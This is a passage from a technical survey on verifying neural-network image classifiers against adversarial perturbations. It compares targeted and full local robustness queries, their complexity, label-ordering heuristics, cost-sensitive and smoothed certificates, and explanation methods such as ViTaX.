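Neither test compared the time for a single target with the time for the full local check. No study seems to have timed both on the same inputs. Wan and colleagues came closest in 2020, when they ran three verifiers on 100 digit images, first with all wrong labels together and then one label at a time. Both runs performed the full local check, so neither gives the time for one chosen label. Their results do suggest that the size of the ball matters. With MIPVerify on the smallest network, going label by label saved 97% of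 the time at the smallest radius and 0.5% at the largest.

To compare the two queries directly, researchers would have to report times separately for balls where local robustness holds and balls where it fails. Where it holds, the targeted query should usually be faster. Where it fails, the local search may end within a second while the targeted one runs to its time limit. An average over all inputs would depend mostly on how many of each kind the researchers chose.

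### Worst-case complexity

One might hope that complexity theory could tell which of the two checks is harder. It puts both in the same class.

A question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that can be checked quickly. "Does this ball contain a counterexample?" is in NP because the counterexample itself is the evidence, and checking it takes one run of the network. The hardest questions in NP are called NP-complete. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every question in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

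Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi proved the same for the narrower question of whether a targeted or untargeted attack exists. They also showed that the untargeted problem stays within NP for any classifier that runs in polynomial time, with or without ReLUs. A classifier can therefore label an input quickly even though deciding whether an attack on it exists belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists conjecture to be harder.

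Certification is the complementary problem of deciding that no adversarial example exists, and Marro and Lombardi show that it is coNP-complete. A "no" answer therefore has short evidence, but a "yes" answer may not. If NP and coNP differ, as most researchers expect, then some networks are robust on a ball even though no short proof of this exists in any format. Marabou's certificates are consistent with this, since they contain an entry for every case in the search and so grow with the number of splits.

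Targeted and local queries belong to the same complexity classes because each can be rewritten as the other. Keeping only a network's outputs for y and t gives a classifier with two labels, and local robustness of this classifier is exactly the pairwise property for t in the original network. Conversely, one can replace all the wrong labels with a single label whose score is their maximum, which extra ReLUs can compute as described earlier. The pairwise property for this combined label is local robustness of the original network. For the never-predicted property, one instead combines all the labels other than t. These changes barely affect the network's size, so a fast general method for one of these queries would also give a fast method for the others.

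The local and targeted queries belong to the same complexity class, but the class describes the hardest network and ball of each size. Someone comparing the two queries has a particular network and ball, and changes only the condition on the outputs. If the network predicts other wrong labels in that ball but never t, a single misclassified input settles the local query. The targeted query needs a proof that no input in the ball is labelled t, and that proof may be enormous.

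The theory also doesn't predict that the proof will be long. A few lines of bound tightening were enough to complete the proof for the two-neuron network at radius 1.

### What makes a query hard

To learn why a particular proof is slow, researchers have to measure the query itself. Ordinary benchmarks make this difficult because when every tool times out, nobody knows whether the property was true. Troxell and colleagues built 225 queries for which they could prove by other means that the network is locally robust. A timeout on any of these queries therefore means that the tool failed to find a proof that exists.

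One of their constructions uses pairs of neurons that can't both be inactive. A small version has the inputs z1 = 0.1 + x and z2 = 0.1 − x, with x between −1 and 1. Each can be negative, so both neurons are undecided, but the two inputs always add up to 0.2, so at least one of them is at least 0.1. A relaxation that treats the neurons separately allows both to output 0. The score of y is the lowest value among many such pairs, counting the larger output from each, and all the other scores are 0. Anyone who knows about the pairing can see at once that y always wins, whereas a verifier that doesn't recognise it may have to split pair after pair. (The rival scores 0.1 + x and 0.1 − x in the previous section caused trouble for the same reason.)

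In another construction, Troxell and colleagues use mixed-integer programming to compute a network's exact robustness radius, then set ε just below it. For each wrong label, they find the smallest change that makes its score equal to that of y, and the radius is the smallest of these distances.

They gave five verifiers up to 600 seconds per query. Four of them could run both constructions, with these numbers of correct answers:

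| Verifier | Paired neurons (14 queries) | Exact radius (31 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 14 | 19 |
| α,β-CROWN | 13 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 6 | 27 |
| Marabou | 2 | 19 |

NeuralSAT did best on one set and solved fewer than half of the other, so a query that one tool can't finish may be easy for another.

To explain such differences, Troxell and colleagues propose five measurements:

- The smallest lead of y over any wrong label among a sample of inputs from the ball. A small positive value means that the property is close to failing, and a negative value means that the sample already contains a counterexample.
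- The distance between this sampled lead and a lower bound from interval arithmetic, divided by the size of the lead.
- The share of undecided neurons.
- The number of different linear pieces that the sample touches, estimated from how much the gradient varies and expressed as a logarithm.
- The number of inputs over which the sensitivity of the lead is spread. It is 1 if only one input matters and r if r inputs matter equally.

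None of these explains every timeout on its own. On a set of digit classifiers from VNN-COMP, the 16 queries that were hardest to bound had interval bounds so loose that the second measurement was at least 200,000. Another VNN-COMP set had seven queries that at most two of the five tools could prove, and their sensitivity was spread over more than 1,000 inputs. The measurements also interact, since a large share of undecided neurons made little difference to the number of timeouts when the lead was sensitive to only a few inputs.

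Troxell and colleagues tested full local robustness, but one can take the same measurements for a single target t by replacing the smallest lead over any label with the lead over t. The share of undecided neurons is the same for both queries because it depends only on the ball and the network, but the lead changes. On a ball that contains other wrong labels but not t, the smallest lead over all labels is zero or negative, which makes the local query easy, while the lead over t stays positive and may be small.

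In the two-neuron network, the targeted query gets harder as ε grows from 0.3 to 0.5, although local robustness already fails at 0.3. The pairwise property for t holds at both radii, and both neurons are undecided at each. At ε = 0.3, the smallest lead of a over t is 0.5 and interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.23. The gap between them is about half the lead, and the bound is still positive, so it proves the property. At ε = 0.5, the smallest lead is 0.1 and the bound is −0.35. The gap is now 4.5 times the lead, and the negative bound can't prove the property without further work.

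The exact-radius construction supports the same conclusion. A local robustness query is borderline only when ε is close to the distance to the nearest wrong label. A pairwise query for a more distant label is borderline when ε is close to that label's distance, and at that ε the local query is already easy to refute using the nearest label.

### Reading a timeout

A timeout on a targeted query doesn't show whether a counterexample exists. The property may hold but the verifier couldn't complete the proof in time, as in every timeout on the queries that Troxell and colleagues constructed. There may also be a counterexample that neither the attack nor the search has found, as with the deliberately hidden counterexamples in VNN-COMP 2026 that PGD failed to find.

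Under the VNN-COMP rules, as Troxell and colleagues describe them, a query counts as robust if no tool finds a valid counterexample, even when some of the tools only time out. This scoring convention relies on the tools that do claim a proof being correct. In a count of certified images, a timeout must count as "not proved".

If the local check has already returned a counterexample, running it longer is pointless, and only the query for t is still open. Sampling inputs from the ball can then show whether t's score comes close to y's. If y's smallest lead over t in the sample is nearly zero, a stronger attack targeting t is a sensible next step. If that lead is large and the verifier's bound is still far below zero, the relaxation is probably too loose, and a smaller ball or a verifier with tighter bounds is more likely to help than running the same verifier longer.

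Definite answers can also be wrong, particularly when ε is close to the exact radius. When Troxell and colleagues set ε to 0.999 times that radius, several verifiers reported counterexamples that didn't exist, mostly because of numerical tolerances. When they set ε slightly above the radius, so that counterexamples did exist, a popular verifier reported proofs for some of the queries. The cause was a bug in its handling of output conditions joined by "or", which the developers have since fixed. A pairwise query for one label has no "or" in its output condition, so running the labels separately can catch such errors. If the combined query returns "unsatisfiable" but the query for one label returns an input that really violates the property, the combined answer was wrong.

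## Which wrong labels are closest, and in what order to check them

A local check that tests the wrong labels one at a time can stop at the first counterexample, so it helps to start with the label most likely to have one. That label depends on the image, the network and the size of the ball, and it isn't always the label with the second-highest score at the unperturbed input.

### How far away each label is

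In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions* (2024), Bosman, Münz and colleagues measured the distance to each wrong label separately. They ran 100 test and 100 training images of a handwritten 9 through three ReLU networks, dropping the images that a network misclassified. For each remaining image and each of the nine other digits, they looked for the largest ε at which a verifier could prove that the network doesn't mistake the 9 for that digit.

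The search covered values of ε from 0.001 to 0.8 in steps of 0.002, with a limit of one hour per query. About 2% of the cases ran out of time or memory, which leaves a wider gap between the proved radius and the nearest known counterexample. Even with one original digit and three networks, this design requires about 5,000 radii, each of which takes several queries.

The distances differ for most pairs of targets. Bosman and colleagues compared them with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which estimates how likely it is that two lists of numbers would differ this much if they came from the same distribution. By their published p-values, 92 of the 108 pairs on the test images (36 pairs per network) differ at the 5% level. These p-values are only a rough guide, because the test assumes the lists are independent and both lists come from the same images.

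Visual similarity between digits doesn't reliably predict which wrong label is closer. A 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0 does, but on the network *mnist-net* the radii for targets 0 and 4 did not differ significantly on the test images (p = 0.58), although they did on the training images (p = 0.015). On *mnist_relu_4_1024*, they differed clearly on both sets. For target 6, the radii on *mnist-net* spread over a much wider range than on *mnist_relu_4_1024* and seem to form three clusters, which Bosman and colleagues cannot yet explain.

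The nearest wrong label can also differ between networks. Bosman, Berger and colleagues compared 12 digit classifiers in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, without fixing a target label. An image that needs only a small change to fool one network usually needs only a small change to fool the others, though the correlation is weaker for test images. But counterexamples for the same image can get different labels on different networks, so the best order for checking labels may also differ.

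### Small leads and steep slopes

A wrong label can be close because the original label leads it by little, or because small changes to the input shift the lead a lot. For a linear classifier and an L∞ ball, the distance has a simple formula:

distance to t = (lead over t at the unperturbed input) / (sum of the absolute slopes of the lead)

Take a classifier with inputs x1 and x2, both 0 at the unperturbed input, and three scores:

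y = 2

b = 1 + 2·x1

c = 10·x2

Label b scores 1 below y, and label c scores 2 below. For each unit of change in the input, b gains 2 on y and c gains 10, so b ties with y at a distance of 0.5 and c at 0.2. The nearest wrong label is therefore c, although it has the lowest score.

For a deeper network, methods such as CROWN compute a linear lower bound on the lead, and the same formula applies to that bound. But the bound depends on ε, because a larger ball leaves more neurons undecided. The verifier therefore has to search for the largest ε that still gives a positive bound, for instance by bisection, which repeatedly tests the midpoint of the remaining range. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes this procedure for a single target and then applies the same linear bound to random noise.

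If the noise in each input is independent, symmetric and never larger than ε, the lead stays positive with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−m² / (2·ε²·s))

where m is the value of the linear bound at the unperturbed input (it must not be negative) and s is the sum of its squared slopes. Two labels at the same worst-case distance can differ greatly by this measure. Add a label d to the example whose score is 0.1 times the sum of 100 further inputs. Like c, it trails by 2 and can gain 10 per unit of change, so its distance is also 0.2. At ε = 0.4, the formula guarantees a positive lead over c with a probability of only 12%, but over d with 99.9996%. An attacker can push all 100 inputs in the same direction, whereas independent noise mostly cancels out.

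On a digit classifier with two layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN certified an average radius of 0.0316. Accepting a 0.01% risk under random noise raised the average to 0.0556. Weng and colleagues averaged over only ten images and give one figure per network, so these results don't show how the radius varies with the target. Averages over randomly drawn targets, such as those reported for CROWN earlier, mix near and distant labels, so they overstate the distance to the nearest label.

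### Sorting and discarding

The simplest method is to order the wrong labels by their scores at a single input. In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath and colleagues ordered the target labels by their scores at the cluster's centre, because satisfiable queries tend to finish sooner. In the example above, this order starts with b at every ε, even when only c has counterexamples.

Wan and colleagues instead compute a lower and an upper bound on each label's score over the whole ball. They use symbolic interval propagation, which keeps each neuron's value as a formula in the inputs for as long as possible. In their example, input p lies between 1 and 3, and input q between 2 and 4. Two neurons compute 2p + q and p + 2q, and the output is the second minus the first. Ordinary interval arithmetic gives 4 to 10 for the first neuron and 5 to 11 for the second, and so −5 to 7 for the output. With the formulas, the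 output simplifies to q − p, which lies between −1 and 3. When a ReLU's input could be either negative or positive, the method replaces the exact formula with a lower and an upper linear bound.

The full check then runs as follows:

1. Compute the range of possible scores for every label over the ball.
2. Discard each wrong label whose highest possible score is below the original label's lowest possible score.
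3. Sort the remaining labels by their highest possible score, starting with the largest.
4. Give the verifier the first label. If it finds a counterexample, stop, because the network isn't robust. If it proves that the label is excluded, go on to the next one. If it returns "unknown", set a flag and go on to the next one.
5. When no labels are left, return "unknown" if the flag is set and "robust" if it isn't.

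After one "unknown", the check can no longer end in "robust", but it is worth continuing because a later label may still have a counterexample. The algorithm is complete if the verifier is complete, and sound if the verifier and the score ranges are both sound.

In the example with labels b and c, the score of y is always 2. At ε = 0.1, b can reach at most 1.2 and c at most 1, so the check discards both and proves local robustness without calling the verifier. At ε = 0.3, it discards b, which can reach at most 1.6, and keeps c, which can reach 3. At ε = 0.6, it keeps both and starts with c.

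### Times with and without the division

Wan and colleagues tested this procedure on the first 100 test images of MNIST, using three networks. One had two layers of 24 neurons, another had two layers of 100, and the third had five layers of 100. They limited each run to three hours. They modified three verifiers, MIPVerify, DeepZ and Neurify, to accept a single target label. DeepZ relies on a relaxation and is incomplete, while Neurify refines its relaxation step by step up to a fixed limit.

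These are the total times for MIPVerify on the smallest network, with ε apparently in steps of the 0 to 255 pixel scale:

| ε | All labels together | One label at a time | Extra time for sorting | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.20 s | 2.18 s | 0.15 s | 96 |
| 3 | 275.48 s | 70.82 s | 0.20 s | 93 |
| 5 | 526.75 s | 348.12 s | 0.37 s | 85 |
| 7 | 764.89 s | 692.29 s | 0.44 s | 53 |
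| 9 | 996.45 s | 971.56 s | 0.49 s | 37 |
| 11 | 1217.51 s | 1210.78 s | 0.51 s | 19 |

At ε = 1, the divided check was 36 times as fast, including the time spent sorting. At ε = 11, it saved half a percent of the time. Most of the images have a counterexample at ε = 11, and a good order could end the check early on those images. The small saving there suggests that the speedup at small radii came mainly from discarding labels rather than from ordering them.

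Depth also reduced the gain. At ε = 1, the time fell from 1,033.85 to 60.65 seconds on the network with two layers of 100 neurons, but only from 3,802.77 to 2,741.02 seconds on the one with five. MIPVerify proved robustness for all 99 correctly classified images on the deeper network, so in principle the sorting step could have discarded every wrong label, but its bounds were probably too loose after five layers. Neither version finished on the five-layer network at larger radii.

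Dividing the check sometimes slowed the other two verifiers. On the smallest network, it cut DeepZ's time from 4.01 to 0.49 seconds at ε = 1, but made it 15% slower at ε = 7, including sorting time. The largest slowdown was 24%, for Neurify on the five-layer network at ε = 7. Separate queries also let Neurify complete some extra proofs before it reached its refinement limit. At ε = 7 on the smallest network, it proved 49 images robust instead of 44, and in less time.

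### Label affinity

A year later, Guo and colleagues introduced a measure that they call label affinity. For a wrong label t it is

affinity of t = (highest possible score of t) − (lowest possible score of y)

and a label with a negative affinity drops out of the list. Their method checks the remaining labels from the highest affinity to the lowest. Because the lowest possible score of y is the same for every t, subtracting it can't change the order. From the same score ranges, the 2020 and 2021 methods therefore discard the same labels and produce the same list.

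They illustrate the effect of the radius with an image of a 7. Without any perturbation, the network gives a probability of 72% to 7, 15% to 3 and 6% to 9. The sorted lists are:

| ε | Labels left to check, in order |
|---|---|
| 3 | none |
| 5 | 3, 9, 2 |
| 7 | 9, 2, 3, 5, 0, 8, 1 |

At ε = 3, the score ranges alone prove local robustness. At ε = 7, label 9 ranks ahead of label 3, the reverse of their order by unperturbed scores.

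To test the ranking, Guo and colleagues counted how often the label in each position had a real counterexample, on six networks and several radii. In most settings, this rate fell with each position down the list. The exception was the five-layer network at ε = 3, where the fourth label had counterexamples more often than the first, which they attribute to loose score ranges.

As in the earlier comparison of separate scores, even perfect ranges can mislead because they pair values from different inputs. A small network in the same paper shows this. Its inputs are x1 between 2 and 4, x2 between 0 and 3, and x3 between 1 and 6. With the third of four labels as the original, the first label gets an affinity of 23 and the fourth an affinity of 7, and the second drops out. But the fourth label can't overtake the third. Write p for ReLU(x1 − 2·x2) and q for x1 + x3. The third score is p + q and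 the fourth is 2p, so the lead is q − p. Since p is at most x1 and q is at least x1 + 1, the lead is at least 1 everywhere. A verifier that bounded the lead directly could discard the fourth label too. (The first score is p + 2q, which is higher than the third at every input in the box, so the third label could not really be the original one. The example only illustrates the arithmetic.)

The 2021 experiments covered eight digit classifiers, including convolutional networks with up to 48,064 ReLUs, and added a fourth verifier, DeepPoly. The largest gain that Guo and colleagues report, a 218-fold speedup, came from DeepZ on a convolutional network with 5,704 ReLUs at ε = 5. DeepZ alone needed 2,362 seconds for the 100 images. The divided check needed 10.54 seconds for sorting and 0.22 seconds for everything else, which makes it about 220 times as fast. (Guo and colleagues subtract 1 from this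 ratio.)

DeepZ alone averaged about 24 seconds per image, so it can't have run on any image in the remaining 0.22 seconds. The sorting step alone must have proved all 100 images robust. The time was saved because a fast bound made a slower one unnecessary, so this result isn't evidence about the value of a good order. At ε = 15, where the verifier had to run, the time on the same network fell from 4,245 to 1,637 seconds.

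Results on Neurify are a better measure of what ordering contributes, because Neurify already discards impossible labels. Guo and colleagues report a speedup of up to 4.55 times for it and credit this entirely to the order. That is doubtful, because the gains were larger at small radii, where few images have counterexamples. When an image has none, the check has to exclude every remaining label, whatever their order. Some of the gain may come from their faster code for computing the score ranges, which they wrote because they found Neurify's own method slow on larger networks.

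### Why the gain fades

As the ball grows, the range of possible scores widens for every label. Fewer wrong labels stay below the original label's lowest possible score, so the verifier has more labels to check. More of these labels also have real counterexamples. The order then matters less, because almost any label the verifier starts with will have a counterexample, which ends the check.

Separate queries can also repeat work. Suppose a verifier needs 10 seconds to compute the neurons' ranges over the ball, then 1 second to exclude each label. Excluding nine labels together takes 19 seconds. If each query starts from scratch, it takes 11 seconds per label, or 99 seconds in total. Separate queries would then save time only if the sorting step leaves at most one label to check, or if the first query finds a counterexample. If the verifier reuses the ranges, nine separate queries also take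 19 seconds.

Wan and colleagues suggest that this repetition may explain some of their irregular results, and they leave reusing intermediate results to future work. But their experiments can't have repeated all the work. At ε = 11 on the smallest network, DeepZ proved no image robust, so under the algorithm it should have checked all the remaining labels for each image unless it found a counterexample. Yet it took only 4.17 seconds in total, compared with 4.11 seconds for the joint check. Either the modified tool kept some results between labels, or it stopped earlier than the algorithm specifies.

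### When only one label matters

Both papers compare two ways of running the full local check, so neither contradicts the earlier finding that checking one label can take longer than checking them all.

Sorting can even widen the difference. In the earlier dog photograph example, a sorted check might try "cat" first and stop almost at once, but the query for "car" would take as long as before.

Fixing a target label leaves the ball and its undecided neurons unchanged. Wan and colleagues argue that it drastically reduces the search space, but this is true only of the set of counterexamples.

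The discarding step also helps with a single label. It discards a label only if the original label outscores it everywhere in the ball, which is the pairwise property. For the image of a 7 at ε = 5, the score ranges exclude 0, 1, 4, 5, 6 and 8 at once. Those six proofs remain valid even if the verifier later finds that the network can classify the image as a 3. At ε = 7, the ranges still exclude 4 and 6. Someone interested only in label 4 would have the answer in both cases without calling the verifier, and should run this test first because it takes little computation.

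Users who want a verdict for every label can't stop early, because they need to run every query. If time is limited, they should start with the labels that would do the most harm if predicted, which may not be the nearest ones.

### Sharing work between queries

Bound propagation already shares the neurons' ranges between the labels of one image. Verifiers can also share results between different radii or different images.

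A counterexample in one ball also lies in every larger ball around the same image, and a proof for one ball covers every smaller one. Bosman and colleagues use both facts to search for the radius of each target. They run two queries at once, at radii a < b. If the query at a finds a counterexample, they stop the one at b, and if the query at b finds a proof, they stop the one at a. Each round that finishes both queries cuts the remaining range to about a third, so six rounds are enough for the 400 possible values of ε.

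Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, share work between images with the same original label. Their verifier, BaVerLy, doesn't combine the perturbation balls at the input, because the images are too far apart. Even the two closest MNIST test images differ by 0.33 in some pixel, much more than a typical ε. The network's computations for similar images tend to converge in later layers, so BaVerLy combines the balls there:

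1. It runs each image through the network and records which ReLUs are active. Images that differ in few of these go into the same small batch.
2. It computes the neurons' ranges for each ball separately, up to a chosen layer.
3. From that layer on, one mixed-integer program covers the whole batch. A 0-or-1 variable for each ball ensures that the program considers the outputs of one ball at a time, and not everything in between.
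4. If the program has no solution, every ball in the batch is robust. If it has one, the variable that equals 1 identifies the ball responsible. BaVerLy checks that ball on its own, reusing the ranges from step 2, sets its variable to 0 and continues with the rest.

The separate check in step 4 is necessary because the ranges at the chosen layer include values that the network can't produce, so the solution may be spurious. BaVerLy adjusts the batch size as it runs because large batches leave more neurons undecided and small ones share little work. It bases the adjustment on how many balls per second it has proved at each size so far.

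On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast on average as checking the images one by one. In the best case it was 4.1 times as fast, cutting the total time from 24 hours to 6. Because BaVerLy is complete, it gives the same verdicts as separate checks if both finish. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen contrast it with two earlier forms of reuse from 2022. One collects proofs from training images and applies them to new images, but it takes hours to prepare and works only with incomplete verifiers. The other transfers proofs between similar versions of a network.

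BaVerLy shares nothing between labels, since its program searches for any wrong label at once. But Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen expect the method to work for other safety properties whose inputs can be divided into parts, and excluding a single target label should be one of them. One batch could then cover many pictures of a green light, with "red" as the only label to exclude. Such a batch might also need fewer separate checks than one for full local robustness, because an image that the network can classify as yellow would need its own check only if red could also score as high as green.

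## What single-label guarantees are used for

A traffic-light classifier with three labels can confuse them in six ways, few enough for its designers to discuss one by one, but a classifier with ten labels can confuse them in 90. Designers can record how bad each confusion is in a cost matrix, which has a row for each true label and a column for each predicted label. An entry of 0 means that the confusion isn't worth preventing.

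### Errors with unequal costs

*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) uses such a matrix both to choose which labels to exclude and to train the network. One of its examples is a malware detector, where accepting a malicious program does more damage than blocking a harmless one.

For an image with true label j, they check only the labels whose cost in row j is above zero. The image passes if, for each such label t,

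lower bound on f_j(x′) − f_t(x′) over the ball ≥ 0

This is the pairwise property for each harmful label, except that a bound of exactly 0 would allow a tie. The bound comes from a relaxation that Eric Wong and Zico Kolter published in 2018.

If every cost is 0 or 1, Zhang and Evans report the share of images for which the method fails to exclude at least one harmful label, counting only images whose true label has a harmful label associated with it. For other costs, they add up the costs of all the labels the method fails to exclude and average over the images. Suppose reading a green light as red costs 10 and reading it as yellow costs 1. An image of a green light then contributes 0 if the method excludes both labels, 1 if it excludes only red, and 10 if it excludes only yellow. The method fails to exclude a label whenever the bound is negative, even if a tighter bound would have excluded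 it, so the average tends to overstate the harm an attacker could do.

Training adds a penalty to the usual loss for each image that has harmful labels:

ln(1 + sum over harmful labels t of cost_t · exp(−bound_t))

With one harmful label of cost 1, the penalty is 0.13 if the bound is 2 and 2.13 if the bound is −2. Raising the cost to 10 raises the penalty at a bound of 2 to 0.86, so training continues to favor a larger lead. Labels with cost 0 do not affect the penalty.

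Zhang and Evans report that, on simple networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, their training leads to substantially fewer failures against harmful labels than Wong and Kolter's training for overall robustness, at about the same accuracy. The comparison is informative because they evaluate both networks with the same matrix. Comparing a network's failures against harmful labels with its failures against all labels would show little, since ignoring some labels can't raise the count.

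The method is hard to scale because, in the worst case, the computation grows with the square of the network's size. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Evans switched to a faster approximation, which gave slightly worse results on networks small enough to run both versions.

### Radii for a smoothed classifier

Randomized smoothing works on much larger networks, but it certifies a smoothed classifier instead of the network itself. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input and predicts the label that the network is most likely to give the noisy copy. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines this technique with a cost matrix.

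Let p_k be the probability that the network gives label k to a noisy copy, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If an attacker moves the input by a Euclidean (L2) distance r, p_y can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_y) − r/σ), and p_t can rise no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_t) + r/σ). The two limits meet at

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(p_t))

Below this distance, y stays more probable than t, which is the pairwise property with probabilities instead of scores. For a set of forbidden labels, Xin and colleagues use the largest p_t in the set in the formula, which gives the smallest of the individual radii. If the set contains every wrong label, the result is the standard radius for full local robustness.

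Suppose σ = 0.5 and the network labels the noisy copies of a dog photograph as follows:

| Label | Probability | Radius against this label |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 70% | |
| cat | 25% | 0.30 |
| lorry | 4% | 0.57 |
| car | 1% | 0.71 |

The label "cat" limits the standard radius to 0.30. If only the two vehicle labels are harmful, the radius is 0.57. Between 0.30 and 0.57, the smoothed classifier may predict "cat", but it can't predict "lorry" or "car".

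The gain can be larger when two harmless labels are nearly tied. If "dog" has 45%, "cat" 44% and "car" 1%, the standard radius is below 0.01, while the radius against "car" is 0.55.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a large network, so Xin and colleagues estimate them from random samples. They compute a radius in two ways and return the larger:

- They find a lower confidence limit for p_y and assume that a single other label receives all the remaining probability. This is the usual method for full local robustness, and it gives no certificate if the limit is below one half.
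- They find a lower limit for p_y and an upper limit for each forbidden label. To keep the total risk of error at α, they allow α/2 for the first limit and divide the other α/2 equally among the forbidden labels.

In the second example, only the second calculation can produce a certificate, because "dog" has less than half the probability.

The formula is a theorem about the smoothed classifier, but the certificate for a particular image is probabilistic, because an unlucky sample can make the estimated radius too large. The certificate also doesn't apply to the original network, so a user who wants the guarantee has to run the smoothed classifier, which uses many noisy copies of the input for each prediction. The certificate covers an L2 ball, and on a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 ball of radius 0.71 contains an L∞ ball of radius only 0.71/√3072, or just over 3/255.

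Xin and colleagues report significantly better certified protection against serious errors than earlier methods on standard and medical image datasets, with overall accuracy largely unchanged. Not all of the improvement comes from the new formula, because they also train the network for larger radii on those errors.

### Groups of labels

Sometimes it is easier to list the harmless confusions than the harmful ones. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) give the example of a photograph that shows two subjects, where the choice between their labels is arbitrary. They define two properties that allow the network to switch between those labels.

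Top-k robustness requires the set of the k highest-scoring labels to stay the same throughout the ball, but their order may change. The relaxed version lets k vary by image, up to a fixed maximum. For affinity robustness, the user lists groups of labels that may be confused with each other. An image passes if, for some k, its k highest-scoring labels all belong to one group and the set stays the same throughout the ball.

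Both properties exclude many labels at once. If y is in the unchanged set and t is not, y outscores t at every input, so the pairwise property holds for every label outside the set.

They can also fail when the pairwise property holds. In the two-neuron network from earlier, with original label a, the labels a and b score highest at the centre. At a distance of 0.5 to the left, t's score equals b's, so top-2 robustness fails there. The pairwise property for t holds up to 0.55, and the network doesn't predict t until 10/9. If a and b are grouped together, the affinity guarantee therefore covers less than half the distance over which the prediction stays in the group.

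Leino and Fredrikson certify these properties with Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the difference between two scores can change. Dividing the lead at the centre by the constant gives a safe distance. In the two-neuron network, a leads t by 1.1 and b leads t by 1, and neither lead changes by more than 2 per unit of input, so the safe distances are 0.55 and 0.5. The smaller one is the top-2 radius. These distances are exact here, but for a deep network a loose constant can make the certified radius much smaller than the true one.

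Networks trained for the relaxed properties reportedly reject fewer inputs and reach higher certified accuracy than networks trained for ordinary local robustness. Part of that gain comes from the weaker requirement, as it would for any property that allows more labels.

### Explaining a decision against one alternative

All the guarantees so far allow every input value to change. ViTaX, a method by Wang and colleagues, allows only some to change and uses the selection as an explanation. For an image of a stop sign, a user might want to know which parts matter most for reading it as a 60 km/h sign, and whether changing those parts by ε could cause that mistake.

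The user supplies the image with its true label y, a target t and a perturbation size ε. ViTaX then works as follows:

1. It computes how strongly each input value affects the target's score and ranks the values from strongest to weakest.
2. It lets the values in the first part of the ranking vary by up to ε, keeps the rest fixed, and computes a range for each label's score.
3. If the lowest possible score of y is above the highest possible score of t (a stricter test than the pairwise property), it tries a longer part of the ranking. Otherwise it tries a shorter one.
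4. It returns the longest part that passes.

Perturbing more input values can only widen the true score ranges, so ViTaX can use binary search. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, the search takes about ten checks.

The target t determines the ranking, but the proof covers every possible change to the selected values, including those that lead away from t. A poor ranking makes the explanation less useful but does not invalidate the proof. The ranking uses only the target's score, so a pixel that raises the scores of t and y equally can rank high even though it does not bring t's score closer to y's.

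The condition that ViTaX checks excludes only t, although Wang and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee that the image keeps its label. The small linear classifier from the discussion of attacks shows the difference. Its scores are y = 1, t = 0.2 + x1 + 0.5·x2 and c = 0.1 + 2·x2, and both inputs start at 0. With ε = 0.5, t can reach at most 0.95, so ViTaX would select both inputs and certify them against t. But at x2 = 0.5 the network predicts c, which scores 1.1. An optional condition in the algorithm would catch this by requiring the highest possible score of t to exceed that of every label other than y and t. Wang and colleagues leave it out of their main experiments because it is often too strict.

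Wang and colleagues compared ViTaX with VeriX, an earlier method that looks for features sufficient to keep the original label against every alternative. They used 100 correctly classified test images from each of two collections, MNIST and the traffic signs of GTSRB:

| | ViTaX, MNIST | VeriX, MNIST | ViTaX, GTSRB | VeriX, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per image | 11.9 s | 699.9 s | 47.2 s | 1,536.3 s |
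| Average number of features selected | 121 | 472 | 31 | 765 |
| Fidelity | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

ViTaX was 59 times as fast as VeriX on MNIST and 33 times as fast on GTSRB. Much of the speedup must come from the search, since VeriX calls its solver once per feature, while ViTaX needs only about ten calls for an MNIST image. The times therefore don't show that a single targeted check is faster than an untargeted one.

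Fidelity measures how much the worst change to the selected features raises the target's score, with a deduction if other labels score higher than the target. This measure favors methods that select features for their effect on the target. The feature counts aren't directly comparable either, because VeriX selects features that have to stay fixed and ViTaX selects features that may change.

A short list of pixels from ViTaX is easier to read but gives a weaker guarantee. On MNIST, the average proof lets 121 of the 784 pixels (about 15%) change and keeps the rest fixed, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can change the whole image. A very short list can also be a warning, because it means the check fails once a few more sensitive pixels are allowed to change.

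The solver also affects the length of the list. On a smaller MNIST network, an exact solver certified 130 pixels on average and took 30.7 seconds, while an approximate one certified 111 and took 2.0 seconds. The approximate solver's looser score ranges made the check fail earlier, so it left out some pixels that were safe to include.

For networks with up to about 694,000 parameters, Wang and colleagues used another solver, CP-Star, and averaged over ten images per network. Each explanation took 55 to 67 seconds. The paper they cite for CP-Star concerns probabilistic robustness analysis, so these results shouldn't count as deterministic proofs. The list again depended strongly on the perturbation size. For the largest network, it shrank from 421 pixels at ε of about 0.10 to 91 at about 0.22. Users have to choose ε. Wang and colleagues note that studies with domain experts are still needed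 to find out whether such explanations help in practice.

### All inputs instead of one

A proof for one image doesn't apply to other images. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) look for a guarantee that covers every possible input. Since no useful classifier can be robust at every input, they consider only inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence, defined as the highest score minus the second-highest.

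For an original label y, a target t and a confidence δ, the property is:

for every input x that the network classifies as y with confidence at least δ, and every allowed change to x, the network does not predict t

This is the never-predicted property, extended to all sufficiently confident inputs. Their tool, VHAGaR, looks for the smallest δ at which it holds.

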